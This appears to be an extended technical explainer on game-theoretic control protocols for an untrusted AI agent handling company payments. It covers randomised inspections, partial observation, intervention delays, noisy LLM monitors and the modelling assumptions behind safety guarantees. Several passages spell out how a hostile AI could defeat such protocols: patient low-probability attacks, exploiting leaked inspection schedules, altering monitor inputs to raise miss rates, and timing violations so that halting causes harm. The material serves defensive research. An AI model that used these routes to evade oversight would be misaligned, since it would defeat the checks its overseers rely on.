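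Coin flips can also close this gap. If the protocol chooses an account at random every minute and the AI can't predict the choice, the gains and losses mostly cancel. Over 480 minutes, the standard deviation of the total change is about 365 euros, whatever the AI does. With hourly flips, it would be about 2,830 euros. Buckdahn and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games whose payoff depends on the final state. If both players randomise independently over short intervals, the lower and upper values approach the same number as the intervals shrink, even when Isaacs's condition fails.

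Sometimes the order doesn't matter, but proving this takes work. *Escaping two moving sensing disks* (2026) studies an evader trying to leave the range of two pursuers' sensors. A three-stage proof shows that reversing the order leaves the value unchanged at every state, even though the paper's strategy for the pursuers may react to the evader's current heading.

### A known protocol with secret coin flips

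An AI might learn how its protocol works from source code, documentation or earlier refusals. This does not weaken a filter that sees every action before it takes effect, because in a turn-based game where both players see the full state, a winning strategy works even if the opponent knows it. De Alfaro and colleagues note that randomising the strategy gives no advantage in such games.

When the protocol and the AI choose at the same time, a protocol that doesn't randomise loses if the AI knows its strategy. The AI can work out each move from the history, as if it saw the move in advance. If the protocol randomises, even an AI that knows all the probabilities can't work out the choice before the protocol makes it.

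It therefore seems reasonable to assume that the AI knows the protocol's strategy but not the results of its coin flips. This is a leader-follower model, or Stackelberg game. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) defines such a game as one in which a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it and responds. Here, the protocol is the leader, and it commits to a set of probabilities:

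min over randomised protocol strategies σ, max over AI strategies τ, of the expected harm

The leader may want to inspect the files with unequal probabilities. Suppose tampering costs the firm 30,000 euros if it affects file A and 10,000 if it affects B. If the protocol inspects A three times out of four and B otherwise, the expected loss is 7,500 euros whichever file the AI chooses. If it inspected each file half the time, the AI could cause an expected loss of 15,000 euros by choosing A.

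In a one-round game with finitely many choices, the protocol can announce its probabilities and get the same result as when both sides choose at once, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. According to *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (2010), Everett showed that the lower and upper values also coincide in reachability games with many rounds of simultaneous moves.

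This equivalence can fail if the leader's move changes which moves are available to the follower, for example when the protocol revokes a credential. Goktas and colleagues study such games and note that their simultaneous-move and Stackelberg solutions may have nothing in common. In their reach-avoid experiments, the Stackelberg strategies were better at both staying safe and reaching the target.

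The coin flips have to stay secret until the AI can no longer change its move. If the AI learns the result in advance with probability r, its chance of success in the original two-file game rises from 1/2 to (1 + r)/2. The random number generator should therefore run somewhere the AI can't read, and preferably only after the AI has acted. Drawing a whole year's inspections at the start gives the same probabilities as drawing them one at a time, but a single leak would then reveal every later inspection.

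### When the AI can try again

A 50% chance of harm in one round grows quickly if the AI gets more attempts. Suppose the protocol restores the file after each failed attempt and lets the AI continue. An AI that picks a file at random each day succeeds within ten days with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%. If the protocol instead halts the AI the first time it finds tampering, the probability of harm stays at 50%.

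De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty with which a player can reach a target:

- *Sure*: one strategy reaches the target in every possible play.
- *Almost sure*: one strategy reaches it with probability 1.
- *Limit sure*: for any ε > 0, some strategy reaches it with probability at least 1 − ε, though perhaps none does so with probability 1.

All three are the same in a turn-based game without chance, but they can differ when the players move simultaneously. For example, the AI in the repeated two-file game wins almost surely but not surely, because the protocol could in principle guess correctly every day forever.

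### A protocol with one inspection

The hide-or-run game, also from de Alfaro and colleagues, shows how the last two degrees differ. A runner hides behind a hill and wants to get home without being hit by a defender who has one snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs and the defender waits or throws.

Replace the runner with an AI that can attack once, and the snowball with the protocol's only inspection:

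| | Protocol waits | Protocol inspects |
|---|---|---|
| AI works honestly | Another round begins | No inspection remains, and the AI can attack freely |
| AI attacks | Harm | The protocol stops the AI |

Suppose the AI attacks with a small probability p in each round. If the protocol inspects in round n, it stops the AI only if the AI's first attack comes in exactly that round:

P(the protocol stops the AI) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ · p ≤ p

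In every other case, the AI either has already attacked or can attack later without risk. If the protocol never inspects, the AI eventually attacks with probability 1. So the probability of harm is at least 1 − p whatever the protocol does. With p = 0.01, it is at least 99%, and the AI's first attack comes after 100 rounds on average. Hiding that the inspection has happened wouldn't help, because this AI ignores that information.

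However, the AI can't reach exactly 1. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) gives a short argument for this. If the AI never attacks first, the protocol can wait forever. Otherwise, the AI attacks with positive probability in some round, and the protocol can inspect in that round.

This argument lets the protocol choose its reply after learning the AI's strategy. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) shows that a single protocol strategy can keep every AI's probability of success below 1. The protocol secretly flips a coin at the start. On heads it never inspects, and on tails it inspects with probability 1/2 in each round until it has used its inspection. An AI that waits for the inspection before attacking will never attack if the coin came up heads. An AI that plans to attack in round n fails with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 25% in the first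 round but only about 0.05% in the tenth. Without the secret coin, the protocol would have to keep lowering its probability of inspecting, which would take unlimited memory.

This doesn't help the firm much, since a patient AI can still make harm arbitrarily likely. The firm would benefit more if a badly timed inspection still did some good. In a variant that Asadi and colleagues analyze, the defender loses only half as much by throwing while the runner hides. This lowers the defender's best guaranteed loss from 1 to 1/2. In a protocol, the equivalent could be an inspection that finds no attack but removes half of what the AI could later damage.

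A deadline also helps, but only slightly. If the task has N rounds and the protocol spreads k inspections over them at random, an AI that attacks once succeeds with probability 1 − k/N. Observing past inspections doesn't improve its chances. Each inspection makes later ones less likely and each round without one makes them more likely, and these effects cancel on average. No other schedule of k inspections does better, because the AI can guarantee itself the same chance of success by attacking in a random round. So ten inspections in a hundred rounds leave a 90% chance of harm.

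Random inspections work much better against harm that takes many steps. If an attack needs twenty actions and the protocol independently inspects each with probability 10%, the AI completes the attack uninspected with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Against an attack that needs only one action, the protocol has to inspect every change before it takes effect.

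## What if the protocol cannot see the true state, or sees it late?

Inspecting every transfer before it takes effect doesn't help if a wrong transfer looks the same as a right one, or if the result of the inspection arrives after the money has gone. In both cases the protocol has to choose a move without knowing which state the system is in. It may then guarantee less than the safe set of the fully observed game suggests, and working out how much less can take far more computation.

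### Choosing a move from observations

*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives each state an observation, which several states may share. The protocol sees only the observation, so its strategy must be *observation-based*, meaning it must choose the same next move after any two histories with the same observations and the same past moves by the protocol. In a fully observed game, every state has its own observation.

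Suppose the firm's bank now holds every transfer for approval, including the right ones, but tells the protocol only that a transfer is pending. Once the assistant has a credential, the game looks like this:

| State | Situation | What the protocol sees | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | The AI holds a credential | "Credential active" | The AI submits the right transfer (to r) or a wrong one (to w) |
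| r | The right transfer is pending | "Transfer pending" | The protocol allows it (to G) or refuses it (to s1) |
| w | A wrong transfer is pending | "Transfer pending" | The protocol allows it (to F) or refuses it (to s1) |

If the protocol could see the full state, it would allow the transfer at r and refuse it at w. That strategy isn't observation-based, because r and w look the same to the protocol. To guarantee that it prevents harm, the protocol has to refuse every transfer, so an honest assistant never gets an invoice paid.

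### Knowledge sets

The protocol can still keep track of where play might be. Its knowledge set K contains every state the system could be in, given the observations and the protocol's own moves so far. After each move, the protocol takes all the states that could come next from any state in K and keeps those that fit the new observation o:

K′ = { v′ : v′ can follow some v in K, and v′ has observation o }

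After the protocol moves, the knowledge set can include only successors under that move, but after the AI moves, it can include successors under any move the AI could have made. So when the assistant submits a transfer, the knowledge set changes from {s1} to {r, w}, and refusing the transfer changes it back to {s1}.

These sets can serve as the states of a new game in which both players see everything, so the attractor algorithm can solve it. John Reif used this construction for games of avoidance, and Chatterjee and colleagues extend it to other objectives. They prove that a player has a deterministic observation-based strategy that always wins the original game if and only if the player has one in the new game.

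A knowledge set counts as a failure if it contains any state in F, because harm may already have happened. The proof by Chatterjee and colleagues assumes that the observations reveal whether a player has met the objective. Avoiding F doesn't require this assumption, since the protocol can treat possible harm as harm, but more complicated objectives need a more elaborate construction.

Now give the protocol a third option at "Transfer pending": it can phone the supplier and check the account number before answering.

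| Knowledge set | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| {s1} | The AI submits a transfer (to {r, w}) |
| {r, w} | The protocol allows it (to {G} or {F}), refuses it (to {s1}) or checks it (to {r} or {w}) |
| {r} | The protocol allows it (to {G}) or refuses it (to {s1}) |
| {w} | The protocol allows it (to {F}) or refuses it (to {s1}) |

The protocol can now check every transfer, allow the right ones and refuse the wrong ones. Here the check makes the protocol useful but no safer, because refusing every transfer was already safe.

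In other games a check is necessary for safety too. Suppose refusing the right transfer also counts as harm, because the supplier would cut off the firm's electricity. The states r and w are still safe in the fully observed game, since each has a correct answer. But no single answer is correct in both, so without the check the knowledge set {r, w} belongs to the attractor, and so does {s1}. The protocol then has to refuse the credential. A filter that tests each possible state separately would wrongly classify {r, w} as safe. It is reliable only if the same fallback policy, such as halting, works from every state in the set.

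### Why the protocol needs memory

In a fully observed game that starts in any safe state, the protocol can prevent harm by giving one fixed answer in each of its states. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this is not enough under partial observation, even if a player only has to avoid or reach a set of states.

Suppose the protocol sees the payee when the assistant fills in the form, but the approval screen then shows only "Transfer pending". A protocol that looks only at the approval screen has to treat all transfers alike, so if late payments are also harmful, it can't be certain of preventing harm. A protocol that remembers the payee can be certain, and the only memory it needs is the knowledge set, which on the approval screen is {r} if the payee was right and {w} if it was wrong.

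The AI needs much less information. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, an opponent can defeat a given deterministic protocol that isn't certain to win by choosing each move from the current state and the number of turns played. The AI doesn't even have to see the state, because if some play against that protocol leads to harm, blindly repeating the AI's moves from that play will cause the same harm. Hiding information from the AI can therefore at most reduce the probability of harm, and never turns an unsafe state into one from which the protocol is certain to prevent it.

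### Games that neither side is certain to win

When both players see every state and take turns, the AI can force harm whenever the protocol can't prevent it. Under partial observation, it's possible that neither side has a strategy that always wins.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which one player, the guesser, wants to reach a target. The opponent moves play to one of two states that look alike to the guesser, who then chooses between two actions. Each action is right in only one of the states. A right guess leads to the target, and a wrong one makes the players start again. The opponent can defeat any sequence of guesses planned in advance, but some sequence of guesses defeats any choices the opponent plans in advance, so neither player can be certain of winning. A guesser who flips a coin each time will still reach the target eventually with probability 1. The hidden move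 has the same effect as the simultaneous moves in the two-file game.

Coin flips can thus give the player trying to reach a target something almost as good as certainty, but they can't do this for a protocol trying to avoid F. If the protocol has no deterministic strategy that is certain to avoid F, it has no randomised one that avoids F with probability 1 either. Suppose a randomised protocol keeps the probability of harm at zero against every AI. If some play it allows reached F, it would do so after finitely many moves. The protocol makes each of its moves in that play with positive probability, and the product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. An AI that made its own moves from that play would therefore cause harm with positive probability, contradicting the assumption. So no play the protocol allows reaches F, and replacing each coin flip with any one of the moves it might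 have chosen gives a deterministic strategy that is certain to avoid F.

The argument fails for the guesser because only an infinite run of wrong guesses prevents success, and such a run can have probability zero.

Randomising can still make harm less likely. If there is no phone check and late payments count as harm, an AI can defeat any deterministic protocol. If the protocol allows a pending transfer with probability 1/2, the chance of harm from that decision is 1/2 whichever transfer the AI submits.

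### From polynomial to exponential time

A game with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 knowledge sets, which is about a million for 20 states and a trillion for 40. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, deciding who wins a reachability game takes polynomial time under full observation but is EXPTIME-complete under partial observation. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems that can be solved in exponential time, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

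When a state is made up of yes-or-no facts, the difficulty of solving the game depends mostly on how many facts are hidden. Suppose there are twenty facts. If the protocol sees eighteen, each observation fits four states, which form 15 nonempty sets. That gives about four million sets across all observations, and a laptop can solve the game. If the protocol sees only fifteen, each observation fits 32 states, which form about 4.3 billion sets for each observation. An engineer may therefore gain more by making a few hidden facts visible than by simplifying the rest of the model.

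Chatterjee and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to solve the game. A protocol that can win from a knowledge set can win from any subset of it, because a smaller set means the protocol knows more about the true state. Their algorithm therefore stores only the largest winning sets and doesn't build the whole game over knowledge sets. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it runs before the AI starts working. While the AI is working, the protocol only has to update one knowledge set and look up what to do.

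### When no algorithm can find the risk

Knowledge sets record which states are possible but not how likely they are. If outcomes are random and the firm accepts a small risk, the protocol also needs the probability of each state in the set. There are finitely many knowledge sets but infinitely many ways to distribute probability over even two states, so the reduction to a finite game no longer works.

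Gripon and Serre (2009), in *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information*, point out that whether the value of such a game exceeds a given threshold is undecidable, even in much simpler models. For example, no algorithm can determine for every such game whether an AI can eventually cause harm with a probability above 5%.

An algorithm can decide a narrower question: whether a player has a strategy that reaches a target with probability 1. Gripon and Serre show this for games in which both players see only part of the state, move simultaneously and face random outcomes. They also prove that deciding the question takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Even a negative answer would give a firm little reassurance, because an AI that can't make harm certain may still be able to make it 99% likely.

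Limiting the number of steps makes the exact risk computable again, because a finite game of fixed length has finitely many histories. The calculation may still take a very long time.

### Acting on old information

A protocol that sees every state, but late, also has to act under uncertainty. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the controller's information is always δ moves old, so the controller has to choose its opening moves before seeing any of the opponent's replies.

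Old observations can be enough if the controller remembers its own moves. Fränzle and colleagues give an example that amounts to three positions and two actions, a and b. In position 1 both actions are harmless; a leads to position 2 and b leads to position 3. In position 2 the controller must avoid b, and in position 3 it must avoid a. After a correct choice in position 2, the opponent moves play to 1 or 3. After a correct choice in position 3, the opponent moves it to 1 or 2. The controller always sees the previous position instead of the current one, and it can still win:

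- If it sees position 2, play is now in 1 or 3, so b is safe.
- If it sees position 3, play is now in 1 or 2, so a is safe.
- If it sees position 1, its own last action determined where play went, and repeating that action is safe.

An engineer can solve a game with delay by converting it into a game without delay. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) note in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* that seeing late is equivalent to acting late. So the engineer can assume that the protocol sees each state immediately but that its moves wait in a queue before taking effect. Each state of the new game combines a state of the old game with the contents of the queue, and the attractor algorithm applies as usual. If the protocol has two possible moves at each turn, a queue of ten moves multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and a queue of twenty multiplies it by about a million.

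Chen and colleagues, who introduced these games, found a faster method. It solves the game for a short delay, prunes the graph, and then repeats this for a longer delay. This works because a controller that can win with a given delay can also win with any shorter one. Fränzle and colleagues report that even a naive version of this method outperforms the queue construction.

They also ask when a controller can win a safety game no matter how long the delay is. They prove that checking one delay is enough, because a controller that wins with that delay wins with every delay. That delay may be exponentially long in the size of the game. The problem is PSPACE-complete.

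If the protocol randomises, its chance of winning can depend on whether the AI can see moves it has chosen but not yet carried out. For every rational probability θ, Fränzle and colleagues construct a game that the controller can win with probability exactly θ if these pending moves are hidden. If the opponent can see them, the opponent always wins. A firm that inspects transfers at random should therefore hide the list of pending inspections from the assistant, as well as the random number generator.

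### Delay in real time

Real delays last seconds or hours, and the protocol may also be unsure how fast the system is changing. Larsen and Zimmermann describe a box on a conveyor belt that passes a drill and a paint station before it reaches a piston. It spends 8 to 10 seconds at each of the three. The controller has to kick the box off the belt while it is at the piston, but it must schedule the kick either 13 or 22 seconds in advance. A box that has just arrived at the drill will reach the piston after 16 to 20 seconds and leave it after 24 to 30. The box is therefore certain to be at the piston from 20 to 24 seconds after it arrives at the drill, so a kick scheduled on arrival, 22 seconds ahead, will work.

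If the box may spend anywhere from 6 to 10 seconds at each station, it can arrive at the piston as late as 20 seconds or leave as early as 18, so no moment is certain to be right and no strategy works. The delay is the same in this version, and only the uncertainty about speed has changed.

Larsen and Zimmermann prove that such games are undecidable if there is no limit on how many actions can be waiting to take effect. With a limit, they can solve the games in doubly exponential time.

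For the reserve account, the calculation is simple. If the recall starts D hours late, the account can lose three thousand euros an hour during the delay and, as before, one thousand an hour afterwards. With x the balance above the floor in thousands and T − t the hours left, the value becomes

V = x − (T − t) − 2D

as long as the delay is shorter than the time left. With ten thousand euros above the floor and eight hours left, the value was 2 without delay. A delay of one hour reduces it to zero, which is no longer safe. It makes no difference whether the hour passes before the protocol notices the payments or between its decision and the recall.

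AI companies have published some of their own intervention delays. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt the output of any model running on the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the reserve account, a 35-second delay would reduce the safety margin by about 19 euros.

However, those 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An hour's delay would cost 2,000 euros of margin. The delay can also be longer. *OpenAI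 took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident in which an alert came after about 12 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

Such delays may be acceptable if harm builds up gradually. But a delayed response can't stop a transfer that takes effect immediately, so the bank has to hold that transfer until the protocol responds. A 35-second delay leaves time to stop a scheduled transfer that the bank executes after one minute, but only if the alert is immediate and the halt also cancels the transfer.

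According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system stops a job by refusing its next request for model output, and the 35-second delay comes from a cache in the authorisation step. The system refuses all requests by default if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. This default also makes sense in the game, because if losing contact left the AI running, an AI that could break the connection could prolong the delay indefinitely.

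### Monitors that make mistakes

Many protocols rely on a monitor, often another language model, that scores each proposed action for how suspicious it looks. The score is also an observation, but a noisy one, since a wrong transfer can get a low score and a right one a high score. Suppose the monitor gives these scores:

| Score | Share of right transfers | Share of wrong transfers |
|---|---|---|
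| Low | 80% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% |
| High | 5% | 70% |

Every score is possible for both kinds of transfer, so the knowledge set is still {r, w} after the protocol has seen the score. A protocol that wants certainty has to refuse everything, just as it would without a monitor. If it accepts some risk, it can trade misses, which are wrong transfers it lets through, against false blocks, which are right transfers it refuses:

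| Rule | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block high scores | 5% | 30% |
| Block high scores and, by coin flip, half of the medium ones | 12.5% | 20% |
| Block high and medium scores | 20% | 10% |
| Block everything | 100% | 0% |

Ray shows that this trade-off has an exact limit for a single decision. The best rule divides the probability of the score given a violation by its probability given a compliant action, and blocks if the ratio is above a threshold. At the threshold, it may have to choose at random. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical theorem in statistics, no other rule that uses the same information can achieve fewer false blocks for the same rate of misses. The firm can do better only by giving the monitor more information.

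The chance that the monitor misses at least one violation grows with the number of attempts. If the AI attempts a violation at each of ten steps and the monitor independently misses each with probability 10%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a miss rate per step below about 0.5%.

Halting the AI at the first block would keep the risk at 10%. But if the rule blocks both high and medium scores, an honest assistant would have only an 11% chance of paying ten invoices without being halted.

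Ray also gives a way to set the threshold from data. The firm collects examples of violations and chooses a threshold at which the miss rate is certified to be at most δ/H, where δ is the accepted risk for a task and H is the number of steps. The average risk per task is then at most δ. This bound holds only if future violations resemble the collected ones, and a hostile AI has an incentive to make them differ. If the AI can change what the monitor reads and so raise the miss rate per step by up to η, the bound becomes δ + Hη. In Ray's tests, a single fixed change to the monitors' input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 monitors. Even an increase of 20 points brings the bound to 100% for a five-step task.

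### How good current monitors are

Ray tested 23 language models as monitors on 132 short instructions, 97 for ordinary tasks and 35 for attacks. For each monitor, Ray calculated how often a randomly chosen attack scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary task. The results ranged from 66% to 86%, where 50% would be chance. Larger models weren't consistently better.

At an accepted miss rate of 5%, the calibration procedure set all 23 monitors to block everything, probably because the sample was small. Ray calibrated each threshold on half of the data, which contains 17 or 18 attacks. The usual formula for this method requires at least 19 attacks to certify a 5% rate, even if the monitor catches them all. The results at higher rates are more informative about the monitors. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better monitors, missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks.

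Ray also tested whether monitors can use the source of an instruction to identify unauthorised tool calls. The test used 123 pairs of calls, with the same action and instruction text within each pair. One instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which an outsider might have written. A monitor that sees only the action can't distinguish the two calls, just as the protocol can't distinguish r from w. Given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in 97% of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

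### When blocking changes what the AI does next

The exact trade-off holds only if the protocol's decision doesn't affect later proposals, but agents can react to a block. Ray describes two systems that have equally accurate monitors and behave identically as long as nobody blocks anything. After a block at the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Preventing all harm therefore requires more blocking in the second system. Logs from unblocked runs, even combined with the monitor's accuracy, can't distinguish the two systems.

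If the firm has a complete model of how the agent responds, it can calculate the best rule for a task of limited length. Let p be the probability that the current proposal is a violation, given everything the protocol has seen. Let w be the cost of blocking a compliant action and λ the cost of a violation. Γ is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. The protocol should block if

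λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Suppose the loss is 10 for a violation and 1 for a false block, and p is 0.2. The left side is then 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If blocking has no effect on the future, Γ is zero and the protocol should block. If blocking tends to provoke worse behaviour that adds 1.5 to later losses, Γ is 1.5 and the protocol should allow the action, even though it would block the same action at the end of the task.

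The best rule also uses memory, because earlier scores and the agent's reactions to earlier blocks affect p. Ray calculated the lowest cost of keeping the risk at or below 5% in a two-step model where the agent can retry after a block. The cost was 0.551 for a protocol that used the full history, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for one with the same threshold at both steps.

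For real agents nobody has such a model, so Ray ran an agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 episodes without a monitor and then repeated them with each of two monitors in place:

| Monitor | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller monitor prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

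In a separate run of 389 tasks, Ray also compared each task's outcome with and without a monitor. For the smaller monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the larger monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes led the agent into attacks that would otherwise have failed. This follows if the agent always behaves the same way in the same situation. If it doesn't, chance could account for some of these cases, and repeated runs without a monitor would show how many.

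## Which assumptions does the guarantee rest on, and what do they cost?

A reach-avoid game guarantees that no AI strategy leads to harm if the model of the system is right. Bajcsy and Fisac describe the ideal as an if-then certificate, under which a failure can occur only if one of the stated assumptions was false. A false assumption can make the computed safe set too small, so that the firm loses useful work, or too large, so that the protocol allows actions that lead to harm.

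### Errors that block work and errors that allow harm

A protocol strategy that wins against an AI with many moves also wins against an AI with only some of those moves, and a strategy that avoids a large failure set also avoids every part of it. Adding AI moves or failure states to the model can therefore only shrink the safe set, while adding protocol moves can only enlarge it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for machines such as drones, where a disturbance like wind takes the place of the AI. If a controller can keep the system in a set of states against one range of disturbances, it can also do so against any part of that range.

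| Error in the model | Computed safe set | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The real AI is honest or plays badly | Too small | The protocol refuses harmless requests |
| The abstraction gives the AI moves it doesn't have | Too small | The protocol refuses harmless requests |
| The failure set includes harmless states | Too small | The protocol blocks work that leads to them |
| The list of AI moves is incomplete | Too large | The protocol grants access it should refuse |
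| The AI can do more per step than assumed | Too large | The protocol intervenes too late |
| The failure set omits a kind of harm | Too large | The protocol doesn't try to prevent that harm |
| The fallback policy isn't safe | Too large | The protocol's own intervention causes harm |

In the payments game, modelling a single move wrongly can cause either kind of error. Once the bank holds scheduled transfers for approval, every state except F and s2 is safe, and the protocol can grant credentials. If the assistant can also change the payee on an approved invoice, the game gains a move from s1 to F, and s1, p2 and p3 join the attractor. If the engineer overlooks this move, the filter grants the credential and the assistant can force a wrong payment. If the engineer includes the move but the bank's software locks the payee, the filter refuses every credential, which prevents wrong payments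 but also leaves every invoice unpaid.

An abstraction that merges several real states into one is cautious only if the merged state gives the AI every move it has in any of those states, and gives the protocol only the moves it has in all of them. Suppose a bank accepts cancellations until five o'clock and the model doesn't record the time. Letting the protocol cancel a transfer would be wrong after five, so a cautious model can't allow it at any hour. Recording whether it is before five lets the model allow cancellation until then, but makes the graph larger.

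Adding states to the failure set is also cautious, but an engineer can add too many. If the AI can always force the system into one of the added states, the starting state is no longer safe, and the method gives no guarantee even against the harms that mattered most. If the engineer leaves a harm out, the filter may cause that harm itself. For example, if only wrong transfers count as failures, the filter may prevent one by deleting the whole payment queue.

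An unsafe fallback policy gives the AI an extra move. If the filter halts the assistant whenever it proposes a forbidden action, a hostile assistant can choose when to be halted. Suppose it is moving the payroll to a new bank and has cancelled the old standing orders but not yet created the new ones. If it proposes a forbidden transfer then, the filter halts it and the staff don't get paid. Baheri and Wei rule this out by assuming that halting is always safe. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, the fallback policy is one of three components that must be trusted for the guarantee to hold, along with the verifier and an estimate of future costs. An engineer can check the assumption by modelling the real consequences of halting and recomputing the safe set.

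### Operational design domains

Engineers record many of these assumptions in an operational design domain, which lists the conditions and behaviour under which a system should be safe. In a game, this domain becomes a bound on the opponent's actions in each state, like the thrust limits in aircraft collision avoidance. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a range of bounds for human opponents. The most conservative allows every action, while a normative bound might exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly taking a harmful action.

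A normative bound makes little sense for an untrusted AI, because the analysis is supposed to cover knowingly harmful actions. The bound should come from something outside the AI. If the bank rejects every transfer above 50 euros, the limit holds whatever the assistant intends, and the firm only has to trust the bank's software. A judgement that the assistant isn't capable enough to find a certain attack is weaker, and it may become false when the firm installs a newer model.

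For tool calls, the bound also has to be correct in more places than it would for a drone. A drone moves continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the edge. Fisac and colleagues use this to show that the assumed bound on disturbances needs to be correct only there. But a single transfer can take an account from far above its minimum balance to far below it, so the bound has to be correct wherever the AI could make such a jump.

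### What a wrong capability bound costs

Suppose the assistant exchanges currency to pay foreign invoices. It can make one exchange an hour, and each exchange loses some money. Total losses must stay within 1,000 euros, and the engineer assumes each exchange loses at most c euros. Every hour the protocol permits or refuses an exchange, using a loss total that is four hours old.

In the worst case, the assistant has lost c in each of the four exchanges that the protocol can't see yet, and it will lose c in the next one. If the assistant works without a break, the protocol may permit an exchange only if

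visible total ≤ 1,000 − 5c

The last column of this table shows how much work an honest assistant could do if each of its exchanges lost 10 euros:

| Assumed c | Highest visible total at which the protocol may permit an exchange | Exchanges by an honest assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 80 |
| 150 | 250 | 30 |
| 250 | None | 0 |

With c = 250, the protocol can still allow some work if it keeps a record of its own decisions. It can permit one exchange, wait until the result is visible, and then permit another as long as the total is at most 750. The honest assistant then makes 76 exchanges, but at a fifth of the speed.

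Now suppose the engineer assumes that c is 50 when it is really 300. A hostile assistant can begin with fifteen exchanges that lose 50 euros each, which is consistent with the assumption. It then loses 300 in each of the next five. The protocol permits the last of these because the visible total is still 750, so losses reach

750 + 5 × 300 = 2,250

Halting the assistant at the first sign of a loss above 50 wouldn't help, because the first large loss becomes visible only after the fifth has happened.

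In general, losses under this rule can reach 1,000 + 5 × (true c − assumed c). Underestimating c by 100 lets losses exceed the limit by 500 euros, while overestimating it by 100 leaves at least 500 euros of the allowance unused. Assuming the wrong delay has similar effects. If c is 50 but the total is nine hours old instead of four, losses can reach 750 + 10 × 50 = 1,250.

### One certificate for many conditions

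The expression 1,000 − 5c gives a threshold for every value of c up to 200. If the bank lowers its cap on losses per exchange, the protocol can use the new threshold immediately. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, do something similar for a car that must stay on a track. They train one neural network to estimate the value function for different track shapes, levels of tyre grip and strengths of disturbance. The safety filter then looks up the value for the current conditions.

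In simulation, a filter designed only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every trial at grips of 0.4 and 0.6. The adaptable filter kept the car on the track at every grip from 0.4 to 2.0, as long as it was given the correct grip value. On the tracks used in training, the car was at most 2% slower than with a filter trained for that grip. Sahin and colleagues also put the filter in a real car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track, which the filter prevented in every session. They still call the learned function uncertified, because it only approximates the true value. Their comparisons across grips also kept the disturbance strength fixed, so they don't show how well the filter adapts to a stronger opponent.

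The simulations also show that assuming too little grip, which sounds cautious, can be about as unsafe as assuming too much. When the true grip was 0.92, the car left the track in 43% of trials if the filter assumed a grip 0.20 too high, and in 40% if it assumed one 0.20 too low. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, the failure rate was about 90%. A filter that assumed too little grip intervened more often, and its overly conservative commands could themselves take the car off the track.

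This is consistent with the rule that giving the opponent more moves is safe, because assuming less grip replaces one model of the car with another, and each allows motions the other doesn't. A cautious engineer has to allow for a range of grips. Sahin and colleagues tried this by using the lowest value within 10% of the assumed grip. The car stayed on the track in every trial and was at most about 9% slower than with the adaptable filter, although these trials centred the range on the true grip. A strict guarantee still requires one response that is safe for every grip in the range, just as it requires one that is safe for every state in a knowledge set.

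### Bounds that tighten with observation

Engineers can also reduce pessimism by learning about the opponent during operation. Fisac and colleagues start with a wide range of possible disturbances to a small drone and narrow it using flight data. Their filter also checks whether new observations still fit the estimate. When they switched on a fan that was new to the drone, the filter detected the mismatch and moved the drone away. Without this check, the same disturbance could make the drone hit the ground.

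*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) applies the idea to an opponent who makes choices. A self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Each type has its own range of possible speeds. The car assigns a probability to each type and updates it as the person moves. While a type's probability is below a threshold ε, the game excludes the moves that only that type could make.

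The state of the game includes the positions of the car and the person, along with the car's current beliefs. The car therefore plans for what it may learn later, and the person can try to mislead it. In one simulation, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type, and the car turned left to make them reveal it. The guarantee depends on an assumption that Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that the person never makes a move that only types to which the car assigns a probability below ε could make. If ε is zero, no type is ever excluded, and the game becomes the ordinary worst-case game.

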